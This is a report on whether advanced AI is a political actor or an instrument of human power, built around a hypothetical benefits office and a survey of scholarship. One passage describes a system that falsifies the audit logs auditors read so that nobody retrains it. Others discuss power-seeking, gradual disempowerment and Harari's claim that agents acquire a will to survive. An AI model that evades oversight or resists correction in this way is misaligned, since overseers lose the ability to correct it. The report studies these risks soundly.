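# Advanced AI as a political actor or as an instrument of human power

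## The question and the terms it depends on

Governments, companies and private individuals use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or inform decisions about other people, such as who gets a loan, which applicants a firm interviews and which bank accounts are frozen for suspected fraud. Policymakers have mostly treated these systems as tools. Others argue that some of them have become actors in social and political life, because institutions hand them decisions and then have to adapt to the results. The dispute spans political theory, administrative law and research on catastrophic risk. Much of it arises because the parties use words such as "agent" and "control" in different senses.

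### A benefits office in four stages

Imagine an office that pays a disability allowance. By statute, anyone with "substantial difficulty in walking" is entitled to it, and officers have internal guidance on how to interpret that phrase. An officer reads each claimant's file, about sixty pages of forms and medical letters, and grants or refuses the allowance.

At the summary stage, the office buys an AI system that reduces each file to one page. The officer still decides every claim, and most people would say that she is the one governing, under a statute that a legislature passed. But she now bases her decisions on that page, and if it omits a physiotherapist's letter, she may refuse a claim that she would have granted after reading the full file.

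At the recommendation stage, the page ends with "grant" or "refuse" and a paragraph of reasons. The officer may reject the recommendation, but she must then write a note, and she has forty files a day. Suppose she follows it in 97 cases out of 100. That rate doesn't show whether she is still the one governing, because it could equally come from an officer who checks every file and agrees or from one who signs whatever arrives. To tell, one would have to know what she would have done if the same files had come with the opposite recommendation.

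At the decision stage, the office lets the system settle routine claims. Letters go out without an officer opening the file, while staff still handle unusual cases and appeals. A manager chose the threshold for "routine", so perhaps the manager governs, but it could also be the vendor that trained the system, or still the legislature. Doctors and advice charities learn which phrasings get a claim through and use them in their letters.

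At the guidance stage, managers ask the system to draft new guidance on "substantial difficulty" from the office's past decisions, most of which the system produced. A senior official reads the draft, changes two sentences and signs it. Later claims follow the new guidance, whether an officer or the system handles them, so the system now influences the rule as well as individual decisions. The office keeps the legal right to switch the arrangement off. People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about who is governing.

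### Two views of the same office

On the instrumental view, AI is a means by which people or organisations act, so any power exercised through it belongs to them. On this view, the benefits office governs at all four stages, whether well or badly, and the useful question is which people inside or behind it are governing. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, treats the human as the central actor and AI as an advanced tool for that person's purposes.

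On the actor view, analysts should treat some AI systems as centres of power in their own right, whether or not those systems have minds. The system becomes one of the parties that govern somewhere between the recommendation stage and the guidance stage. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) therefore places some AI systems beside people, the state and enterprises as a fourth kind of actor.

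The choice matters in law. A claimant who appeals a refusal needs a decision-maker to appeal against, and the legal standards for delegating decisions, giving reasons for them and reviewing them in court are still designed for human officials. Lawyers who hold the instrumental view will look for the human choice behind the refusal, such as the manager's threshold or the vendor's design, while those who hold the actor view will also ask whether the law should limit the system's role directly.

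The choice affects where institutions place checks. If an office is using AI as a tool, it needs better procurement, better training and audits of the people in charge. If the system itself takes part in governing, the office may need something closer to the arrangements that let courts, ministries and legislatures restrain one another.

### Three threats

The analysis of catastrophic risk also depends on whether AI is treated as a political actor or as an instrument. It must distinguish three cases: people could use AI to seize power, AI systems could seize it themselves, or people could gradually lose influence without anyone seizing power.

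*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers the seizure of power by people. Power concentration here means a small group gaining far more control over others than existing checks allow. Large undertakings have so far needed large workforces (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak), and leaders had to persuade those people that the plan was at least acceptable. With enough AI labour, a small group could carry out its plans without those workers, and in the extreme case could stage a coup. In the benefits office, a minister might have the vendor tune the system to refuse more claims from districts that vote for the opposition.

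Seizure by AI systems is a form of active loss of control, a term that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes from the International AI Safety Report. It means that the systems evade or oppose human oversight. The most severe form is power-seeking, because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. In the office example, the system might have acquired a goal in training of keeping refusals near some target, and might falsify the logs that auditors read so that nobody retrains it.

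People can gradually lose influence without anyone cheating. The same paper describes a passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions because they trust the systems or face competitive pressure, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry to whole economies, cultures and states. In the office, the officers who could judge a sixty-page file retire and nobody trains successors. When the legislature wants to amend the statute, it asks the system what the amendment would do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an end point where people keep formal authority but have lost effective influence. It reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where they have also permanently lost any realistic means of regaining that influence, which would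 exclude an office that could still hire and train officers.

Real cases could mix these. In a fictional scenario that 80,000 Hours uses, executives of two AI companies don't need to stage a coup, because their systems draft most of a government council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter the information that other members see. Influence shifts from nearly everyone to a few people.

An analyst's initial picture of AI partly determines which threats they take seriously. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman interview podcast. They compared 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable and permanent loss. About two-thirds of the underlying disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and only about a tenth concerned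 values. The main disagreement was over whether AI is a designed artefact whose makers can anticipate and control its behaviour, or a process whose capabilities and failures exceed what people can foresee. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, so the proportions may not hold for researchers in general.

That distinction is similar to the one between the instrumental view and the actor view, but not the same. Engineers could fully understand a system and still have put it in a position that nobody can bypass, while a highly unpredictable system could remain in a laboratory and govern nothing.

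### Agents, actors and persons

In this report, an agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing actions based on what it takes its situation to be. Researchers disagree about how much a system must be able to do to count as an agent. An older textbook definition includes anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out that this would include a thermostat, and prefers to treat agency as a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, require that a system be able to carry out complex and impactful goal-directed action across several domains, with limited external control. They do not require a human-like mind. A robot can cross a room and do a job there without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's.

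Margaryan's conditions for agency are much stricter. An agent must act with forethought and intention, regulate its own conduct and reflect on it, and Margaryan argues that current machines do none of this. Margaryan was answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had said that AI is an agent, not a tool, because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. The two apply different tests, so they would still partly disagree about whether AI is an agent even if they agreed completely about what the machines do. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes more generally that AI researchers set far looser conditions for agency than people do when they discuss human beings.

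Autonomy is only one component of agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list three others: efficacy (how much a system can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals and the generality of its skills. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how people assign causal responsibility, varies autonomy in its scenarios and holds the other components fixed. Similarly, when the benefits office moves from the recommendation stage to the decision stage, its managers give the software more freedom to act without an officer's approval, though the software itself may not change.

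An entity is a societal actor if others must treat its outputs as decisions, must plan around them and cannot easily bypass them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, who propose this test, apply it to companies and states as well as to AI. They exclude markets, which shape everyone's behaviour but have no organised centre that issues identifiable decisions. A political actor is an entity that takes part in making, interpreting, applying or contesting rules that bind others. The only large employer in a small town is a societal actor even if its owners take no part in politics. A lone claimant who challenges a rule in court is a political actor, though other people can ignore her.

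Agency does not imply either, as a chess program shows. The program is an agent in the sense above because it pursues a goal and chooses each move based on the position on the board. But it has no part in politics, and nobody outside the game has to plan around its moves.

A legal person is an entity that the law allows to hold rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued. A company is not a human being, but it is a legal person because a legal system grants it that status. A moral agent can grasp moral reasons and deserves blame for ignoring them. A newborn child is a legal person but not a moral agent. The two views barely differ on whether present AI systems are moral agents. Margaryan denies that they are, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues do not claim that they are.

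### Delegation, control and accountability

Delegation means handing a decision, or a step towards one, to someone or something else while keeping the formal right to take it back. The principal is the person or body for whom the delegate decides, as a lawyer does for a client or directors do for a company's shareholders. Lawyers and economists also call the delegate an "agent", a separate sense of the word that the following sections avoid. There is often a chain of principals. The legislature delegates to a ministry, the ministry to the office, and the office to its officers. From the summary stage onwards, part of each officer's work passes to the system.

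Control is the ability to steer an outcome towards what one wants, as distinct from merely causing it. A flood in the archive might cause a thousand refusals and would control none of them. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, build a fuller account on the same idea. To be in control is to be able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They separate the entity that sets the goals from the system that it uses to reach them, and they give four conditions:

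- The entity can set its goals and revise them later.
- Its system has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- The system has enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in its way.
- The goals of the system's parts fit the larger goal and one another.

The failure of a single condition can be enough for people to lose control. The benefits office learns about bad refusals mainly from appeals. If refused claimants give up appealing, the managers can no longer sense their own error rate, and they lose control of it without anyone else gaining that control. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control because of AI without any AI system gaining it.

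Influence over rules is weaker than control. It is the degree to which a rule's content or application would differ if one party's input differed. Suppose the system's draft could have defined "substantial difficulty" as being unable to walk 50 metres or as being unable to walk 200. If the senior official would have signed either version, the draft had a great deal of influence over the rule, whether or not the system wanted anything.

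Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. An officer is accountable if a tribunal can overturn her refusal and a manager can discipline her for a careless one. A letter explaining the refusal provides no accountability if no one has the power to act on the reasons it gives. Writers on the subject speak of a responsibility gap when a harm occurs and no person meets the usual conditions for being held responsible, such as having known of the danger and been able to prevent it.

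### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text. Added software lets them use tools to search the web, run code and operate other programs. They can carry a task through many steps without a person directing each one. Companies also sell teams of these systems. In November 2026 the AI company Perplexity launched a product whose always-on agents divide work among themselves, according to Qué!'s *Perplexity Teammates llega para plantar cara a OpenAI* (2026).

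A common measure of AI performance on long tasks is the "time horizon" used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long a model can run unattended. By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for METR's existing tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

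The update found continued exponential gains on some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful. OpenAI's figures from the same week are also uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one specialised area.

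These tests cover software and research work, so they apply only loosely to a benefits office. Still, someone can verify in a minute whether a file is missing a form, while the question the office hands over at the guidance stage, what "substantial difficulty" ought to mean, has no right answer that can be checked that way.

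## The case for treating AI as an instrument

People hold the instrumental view for different reasons. Some argue that machines do not meet the requirements for agency. Others look at how language models work and class them with libraries, markets and bureaucracies. A third group focuses more on how organisations adopt AI than on what AI is, and expects those organisations to stay in control. These arguments can fail separately. If AI systems turned out to plan ahead and reflect on their plans, the first argument would be much weaker, but the third would barely be affected.

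### The person at the helm

Margaryan sets the picture of AI as a tool against two others. In one, AI is a competitor that displaces people, and this is where Margaryan places Harari's claim that AI is an agent. In the other, AI is a collaborator. Margaryan rejects that friendlier picture too, because collaborators need to be of similar status, capable of comparable intentional action and responsibility. The argument for the tool goes like this:

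- Agency takes forethought and self-reflection, which current machines lack.
- When a person uses an AI system, then, the person is the only agent present, and the goals are that person's.
- AI should therefore stay firmly under human control and serve human purposes.

The last step moves from how things are to what people should do, so it needs a further premise, presumably that only a being able to judge goals ought to set them. *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (Ober and Tasioulas, 2024) defends a version of that idea. It argues that people can ask whether they ought to pursue a goal at all, and can understand and answer challenges with reasons. They learn to do this by living among other people in a shared world, and language models do not live that way. On this view, an AI system should come into use only once people have settled the ends and the acceptable means.

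On this account, the benefits office could let its system search a file for the physiotherapist's letter, but not decide what "substantial difficulty" ought to mean. Ober and Tasioulas also propose a qualified right to a human decision, which would keep AI out of some decisions and let people opt out or appeal in others.

Much of this case is about what people should build. Ober and Tasioulas think it would be foolhardy to rule out future AI systems whose understanding and practical reasoning truly match people's. But they argue that nobody should build such systems, and that if somebody did, people could not morally use them as tools, even if they still had the power to. They draw this warning from Aristotle's defence of slavery. Aristotle thought a good community depended on servants who could follow reasoning but not deliberate for themselves. He wrote that if shuttles could weave on their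 own, masters would have no need of slaves. Yet he admitted that an observer could not tell a "natural slave" from anyone else. Ober and Tasioulas conclude that he invented the category because his theory required it.

Proponents of this view use "AI is a tool" both as a description of present machines and as a rule for future ones. *Keep the Future Human* argues almost entirely for the rule. It forecasts that AI itself will win the current race between developers, and it proposes that governments close the "gates" to autonomous, general-purpose systems that are smarter than people. This proposal assumes that AI is not a tool by nature and could stop being one.

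The descriptive half has become harder to test. AI systems in late 2026 divide a long job into steps, check their results and change the plan when a step fails. Whether that is forethought depends on whether the word refers to what a system does or to what it must have in mind while doing it. Ober and Tasioulas expect machines to simulate virtue more and more convincingly without possessing it. They quote the example of a bomb-disposal robot, which has no courage because it has no fear of death. They may well be right, but if convincing behaviour is no evidence, observers have much the same difficulty as Aristotle's did, because it is unclear what would show that a machine had become the kind of being that people may not use as a tool.

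Even if the humanist argument succeeds, it does not settle who governs, because the actor view does not require AI systems to have minds. Margaryan warns that people may come to depend on their tools and the logic built into them, and lose some of their own autonomy. An officer who handles forty files a day may be the only agent involved and still do what the system's page leads her to do.

### Models as social technology

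In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that large societies rely on summaries, because nobody can coordinate millions of people using full information. A price condenses what thousands of producers and buyers know about a good, and an election result condenses millions of opinions. These summaries are lossy, meaning they discard detail that nobody can recover from them. Farrell and colleagues call markets, bureaucracies and democracies social technologies because they produce summaries that people use to coordinate. Writing, print and libraries are cultural technologies, which pass knowledge from person to person.

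They argue that a large model combines the two because it statistically summarizes an enormous body of human writing or images and lets users rearrange that material in new ways. They conclude that large models are a new cultural and social technology, and that people who see them as intelligent agents misunderstand them. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's drafts. They suggest that people overlook this because humans have long used fictional agents, such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit, to pass on information, and chatbots are the successors of those characters.

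Farrell and Shalizi, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, apply the argument to bureaucracy. A statistical model that performs well on average trades away performance in rare cases, and may give no sign that a case is rare. They quote the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who argue that an official uses a new kind of case to refine her understanding of the policy, while an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training. Suppose a claimant can walk 200 metres on Monday and cannot stand on Tuesday. A benefits officer may realise that the guidance doesn't account for fluctuating conditions, whereas a trained system is more likely to classify the claim using its existing boundary.

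They also answer writers who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all intellectual tasks, to replace officials and carry out a leader's orders exactly. Officials have to trade off goals that can't be measured on the same scale. In the 1930s, for example, the US Work Projects Administration had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. An optimiser can find the best policy only after someone has decided how much each goal counts, and that decision is political. The benefits office would have to decide how many wrongful refusals it will accept to prevent one fraudulent payment.

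This is a good reason to think that no machine can discover the right answer, but a weaker reason to think that people will keep supplying it. Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge that an official can ask a language model to balance competing goals and see the result, although there is no general way to measure how well it has done. An office short of time could adopt the result anyway, and the system's weighting of those goals would take effect whether or not it was correct.

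### Instruments with political effects

AI can be an instrument without being harmless or neutral. The political theorist Langdon Winner made this point about technology in general in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). One of Winner's cases is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. The machines were expensive and suited large farms. Between the early 1960s and 1973 the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 to about 600, and the harvester also eliminated tens of thousands of jobs. Winner thought that research, engineering and profit had reinforced one another until the machine favoured some people's interests over others', without anyone plotting against small farmers or farm workers.

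Winner also thought that some technologies require, or at least strongly favour, a particular arrangement of power. An atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command, whatever kind of society owns it. AI might be one of these technologies. Farrell and Shalizi suggest that if small, cheap language models can do much of the work of big ones, the economy around them will be less centralised than if large models remain far more capable.

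The summaries that social technologies produce can have similar effects. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from the historian William Cronon's account of nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The grades made a national market possible, but they also let grain elevator owners mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to sell it at a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble mobilising against a system that looked technical and was rigged in ways that were hard to explain. A claimant whose file the benefits system has compressed to one page could be in the same position.

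States can use AI as an instrument too. Davutoğlu argues in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* that the US government now treats the leading AI companies' models as a strategic capability, though it has not nationalised the companies. Federal agencies seek early access to the models, and export controls on advanced chips influence where companies can build the next ones. Companies that once presented themselves as serving all of humanity find that position hard to keep. On this account, AI is not neutral, because states use it as an instrument.

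An instrument can still be powerful. Farrell and colleagues say that thinking of large models as cultural technologies should raise estimates of their potential impact, because earlier ones such as print, markets and bureaucracy were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They don't yet know whether large models will matter as much.

The comparison does pose one problem for the instrumental view. Nobody controls the price mechanism the way a person controls a hammer, so its effects are harder to credit to a user. Farrell and colleagues describe how central banks were misled by their own summary of the financial economy, which reduced it to a few key variables and gave little attention to the housing market, where the instability behind the 2008 crisis was building. Farrell and Shalizi hesitantly bet that a bureaucracy equipped with language models will be harder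 to control than its critics fear and its supporters hope. If they are right, people may divide the gains and losses from AI among themselves without any of them controlling the outcome.

### Whether large models have become agents

Farrell and colleagues claimed in March 2025 that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents, and that adding data and computing power to the same designs ("scaling") will not change this. They wrote that humans and other animals perceive a changing world and act on it, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design new goals. They saw no reason in principle why an artificial system could not do the same one day, but thought all existing attempts were very far from it.

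A month later, Shalizi (2025) argued more bluntly in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* that language models do not reason or plan, and that they lack goals even in the sense that a thermostat has one. On this view, prompting a model to be an agent produces only the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. Shalizi thinks worrying that such models will grow into uncontrollable intelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about a library's card catalogue going feral.

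That is no longer a good description of the systems companies sell. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92 in computing charges and without human correction during the final run. In Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, the two and their co-writers were sceptical of the details, because the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines, Google released neither the code nor the logs, and students often write toy operating systems that an agent could have copied. Even so, they counted the experiment as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Kapoor and Narayanan are leading defenders of the instrumental view, so this concession carries some weight.

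Shalizi's thermostat has a goal in a minimal sense because it measures the gap between the actual temperature and the set one and acts to close it. A coding system that runs a test, reads the error message, edits the program and runs the test again also acts to close a gap, but by far more varied means. The model and the software that carries out its instructions form this loop together, and a card catalogue has nothing like it. Shalizi could reply that the model itself still only produces text. But claimants at the benefits office would be dealing with the whole system, which acts on that text when another program turns the word "refuse" into a letter.

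The exact claim about scaling is harder to refute, because besides scaling models, developers trained them by trial and error on tasks with checkable results and connected them to tools. Farrell and colleagues may therefore have been right that scaling alone would not be enough, but they were wrong to treat agent-like AI as hypothetical, at least if an agent need not have a human-like mind. Whether AI can design new goals, an ability on their more demanding list, remains open to dispute, because people gave Google's agents their goal in lengthy instructions.

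In 2026, Farrell and Shalizi still called it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". They cite research by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, who found that models become more of a "hot mess" the longer they reason, and that scaling does not readily solve this. They also argue that AI summaries would lose information even if something like AGI produced them, and that rival factions would still fight over who gains from what the summaries leave out. These last points hold up well whether or not a system is an agent, since human officials are agents and they simplify too.

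Their doubts about difficult trade-offs also fit METR's findings on judgement and an August 2026 essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's list, *At a glance*. The essay argues from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. The findings and the essay both concern research, so they provide little direct evidence about welfare claims or other public decisions.

Another difficulty with the charge of a category error is that a social technology can have agents as its working parts, as bureaucracies have officials and markets have traders. Shalizi retells a story from January 1956, when the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted to run a theorem-proving program but their computer was on back order. They gave index cards to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, and each person played one part of the program. The group proved the theorems. Shalizi's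 point is that a social organisation and an information-processing system can be hard to tell apart. The participants also remained agents while they followed their cards.

The same reasoning applies if AI agents take over officials' posts. The office would still be a social technology, with artificial agents doing some of its work. Farrell and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that social technologies work only because individual humans keep supplying them with new beliefs and values. That is a reason to worry about an office where people no longer do this, but it doesn't show that the AI systems there are not agents.

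### Control through institutions

Earlier social technologies needed taming, and people built institutions to do it: libel law and peer review for print, deposit insurance and securities regulators for markets. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, expect something similar for AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) is the most developed policy version of the instrumental view. By "normal" they do not mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They present the thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. In outline:

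- AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when researchers invent it.
- Where mistakes are costly, organisations deploy it slowly, because they have to test products, satisfy regulators and reorganise their work.
- Slow deployment gives firms, regulators and legislatures many points at which to limit what a system may do.
- People and organisations can therefore stay in control, even if AI's capabilities keep increasing indefinitely.

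Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI will become ever more capable, and propose to stop it from turning capability into dangerous amounts of power. Most of their methods come from ordinary engineering. Operators can limit a system's access to what its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on having a person approve every decision. They say that a system that works this way either loses out to less safe competitors or ends up with a person who approves decisions without scrutiny, as could happen with the benefits officer at the recommendation stage.

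Narayanan and Kapoor offer a good deal of historical evidence that deployment is slow. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also surveyed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of all working hours. The last figure predates today's agents and is weak evidence of current use.

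Critics have questioned whether slow impact means that AI will be controllable. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the online forum LessWrong, argues that gradual impact does not imply that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, since impacts might be gradual only at first. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, partly answers this by arguing that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that these limits exist, but as "should be" indicates, they are also asking people to maintain them, and they say openly that their view is as much a prescription as a prediction.

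Kapoor and Narayanan have also conceded that slow adoption does not protect against everything. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of AI as one more general-purpose technology for the labour market, but not for AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. He argued that these dangers justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case for safety against misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on governments investing in resilience, which they admit governments have been reluctant to do. Their original essay does not discuss military AI.

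The argument also depends on how well people can supervise AI with AI's help. Narayanan and Kapoor think control is tractable if AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. They grant that chess is an exception, because a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. They expect few real tasks to be like chess, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If assessing disability claims turned out to be more like chess, an officer who overruled the system would usually make the decision worse, so her formal authority to do so would be of little use.

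The case for treating AI as an instrument then depends on how well institutions test systems before relying on them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system must perform well in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, but one of their own examples suggests otherwise. Hospitals used a tool from the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after it had appeared accurate in internal tests. In practice it missed two-thirds of cases. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example to explain why organisations are cautious about complex models, but it also shows that a faulty system can pass internal tests and be used in hospitals.

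They expect commercial pressure to help, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Self-driving cars are an example. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence, while the more careful Waymo pulled ahead. They give social media as a counterexample, because its harms are hard to trace to a product and regulators have been slow to act. The benefits office looks more like social media, because a claimant who is wrongly refused and gives up saves the office money, whereas a passenger's injury is visible and expensive for the company that caused it.

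## The case for treating AI as an actor in its own right

Narayanan and Kapoor expect courts, regulators and firms to keep AI in check with much the same methods they use for other technologies. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think these institutions misunderstand what they are dealing with. The "Digital Gorilla" in their title is the proverbial 800-pound gorilla, which sits wherever it likes while others make room. They apply the term to only some AI systems and limit their remedies to liberal democracies with market economies.

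### The trouble with familiar categories

Legislators usually approach a new technology by asking which familiar thing it resembles. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call this habit an "analogy trap" when applied to AI. On their reading, the European Union's AI Act variously treats AI systems as products that need an assessment before sale, as infrastructure within regulated sectors, and as intermediaries that must disclose information to the public. They find similar mixtures in American and Chinese policy.

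Each category draws attention to some harms and away from others. If the law treats the benefits office's system as a product, the vendor must test it before the sale, but those tests come too early to catch what happens once doctors learn which phrasings get a claim approved. Data-protection law lets a claimant contest her own refusal but gives nobody a good way to complain that the office's interpretation of "substantial difficulty" has shifted for all claimants. Regulators who treat the system as infrastructure will check it for known types of failure, which assumes that someone can list them in advance.

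Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues compare this with the confusion over cryptocurrencies. American authorities treat digital assets such as Bitcoin as property for tax purposes, as commodities for one regulator, and as securities if they pass a test for investment contracts. British courts and regulators also wavered before recognising cryptoassets as a new form of property. The example gives the actor view little support, because Britain extended an old category and didn't have to declare Bitcoin an actor. It also isn't always a fault for one object to fall under several laws. A car is a product when a dealer sells it, a hazard when someone drives it and collateral when a bank lends against it.

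*Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) makes the more basic complaint that Western law divides entities into things and persons, and autonomous AI fits neither category comfortably. Its examples include elderly patients who become attached to care robots, and software that negotiates contracts on its own. But the paper looks for graduated categories between thing and person, so one can share its complaint without accepting the claim that AI is a fourth actor in society, which needs a separate argument.

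### A test based on how others behave

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe their claim as functional rather than ontological, meaning that it concerns the role a system plays and not what kind of being it is. They take no position on whether AI is conscious. They ask when people in practice treat something as an actor, and they use companies and states as the model. People could bargain with a company, regulate it or sue it without believing it had a soul. Diplomats speak of what a foreign government wants, although its "decision" may result from a struggle between several ministries. On this account, the law came to recognise companies as persons because people were already dealing with them that way.

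Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use this history to derive their three conditions for a societal actor: others plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. They think some AI systems already meet these conditions. A bank freezes an account because fraud-detection software has flagged it, hiring managers interview the candidates whom a screening program has passed, and millions of drivers change their routes when a navigation app recalculates. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues see these as cases of one actor responding to another, not of people using a tool.

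In the bank example, whether the software seems like an actor depends heavily on the observer's role. A customer whose card stops working would say that the bank froze the account. The employee on the telephone, who can see the flag but can't remove it, has more reason to treat the software as a separate party. The executive who bought the software and approved its threshold may well think of it as a tool.

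### Harari, Runciman and Latour

Harari reaches a similar conclusion from AI's own abilities. In a January 2026 talk at Davos, included in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), Harari said that a person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or attack someone, whereas AI is a knife that can make this decision itself. Harari said that AI can also invent new kinds of knives and lie, and that the past four years had shown that AI agents can acquire a will to survive. This last claim is much stronger than the argument needs.

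Harari's test therefore differs from that of Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, and the two pick out different systems. Fraud-detection software may only compute a number, so it hardly fits Harari's image of a knife that makes up its own mind, but the bank's customers and staff have to deal with the result. An autonomous program that forms and carries out its own plans would fit Harari's image even if nobody had heard of it. Margaryan's objection about forethought applies only to Harari's test.

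The comparison with companies and states owes more to the political theorist David Runciman. *The Handover* (Runciman, 2023) argues that people have been building superhuman artificial agents since the seventeenth century, first as modern states and later as corporations. These agents outlast their members, and people can copy their design from one country to another. The book begins with Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an automaton, a giant artificial man. Runciman defines these agents by their ability to act in the world, which does not require thinking. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating without knowing what it is doing or why. He had already presented the comparison to AI researchers in a 2017 talk, *States, corporations, thinking machines*. Blake Smith's review in the *Literary Review* places the book in a tradition that includes Max Weber and Michel Foucault,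 who saw modern organisations as having ways of "thinking" unlike those of individual people.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite Runciman as observing that the handover of decisions to AI has already begun. His book only partly supports this. Much of the handover in its title is to states and corporations, which Runciman regards as older machines and expects to compete for control of AI. He told the journalist Helen Lewis that if killer robots ever destroy humanity, it will be because people lost control of their political and economic machines, not of the robots (*Lewis-Runciman transcript*, 2023). The Kirkus Reviews reviewer read the book as a critique of AI "in the hands of human actors". But Runciman also raises the possibility that states, corporations and AI systems will cooperate and leave people out, which is closer to the view of AI as an actor.

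The French sociologist Bruno Latour went furthest in treating things as actors. His actor-network theory, which Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues mention but don't build on, treats agency as distributed across human and non-human elements. On this view, a speed bump acts when drivers slow down for it. This usefully corrects the assumption that only minds can affect events. But it is awkward support for treating AI as a fourth societal actor, because it gives no reason to single out the software. If a claim is refused, for example, and agency is spread across the officer, the form, the statute and the program, then the whole arrangement refused it, rather than the program alone.

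### Where the power is supposed to come from

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list four qualities that make some AI systems resemble institutions. One is "distributed collective intelligence". A fraud detector, for example, learns from transactions across a whole financial network, so its output reflects patterns that no single person could have found. Another is "normative embeddedness", meaning that a system has value judgements built into it, often without anyone stating them. They cite an algorithm that hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. It used past spending to measure medical need, and therefore underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom hospitals had historically spent less.

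The other two qualities make a system hard to understand and hard to remove. "Operational opacity" means that even a system's designers cannot fully trace how it reaches a result. "Infrastructural embeddedness" means that an organisation has rebuilt its procedures around the system and its staff have become expert in working with it, so removing it would be disruptive. The organisation then finds it easier to buy an updated version than to rethink how to do the work without one.

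The paper separates these qualities from five capabilities, which are the things a system does:

- Epistemic: it selects and interprets information, as a search engine does when it ranks pages.
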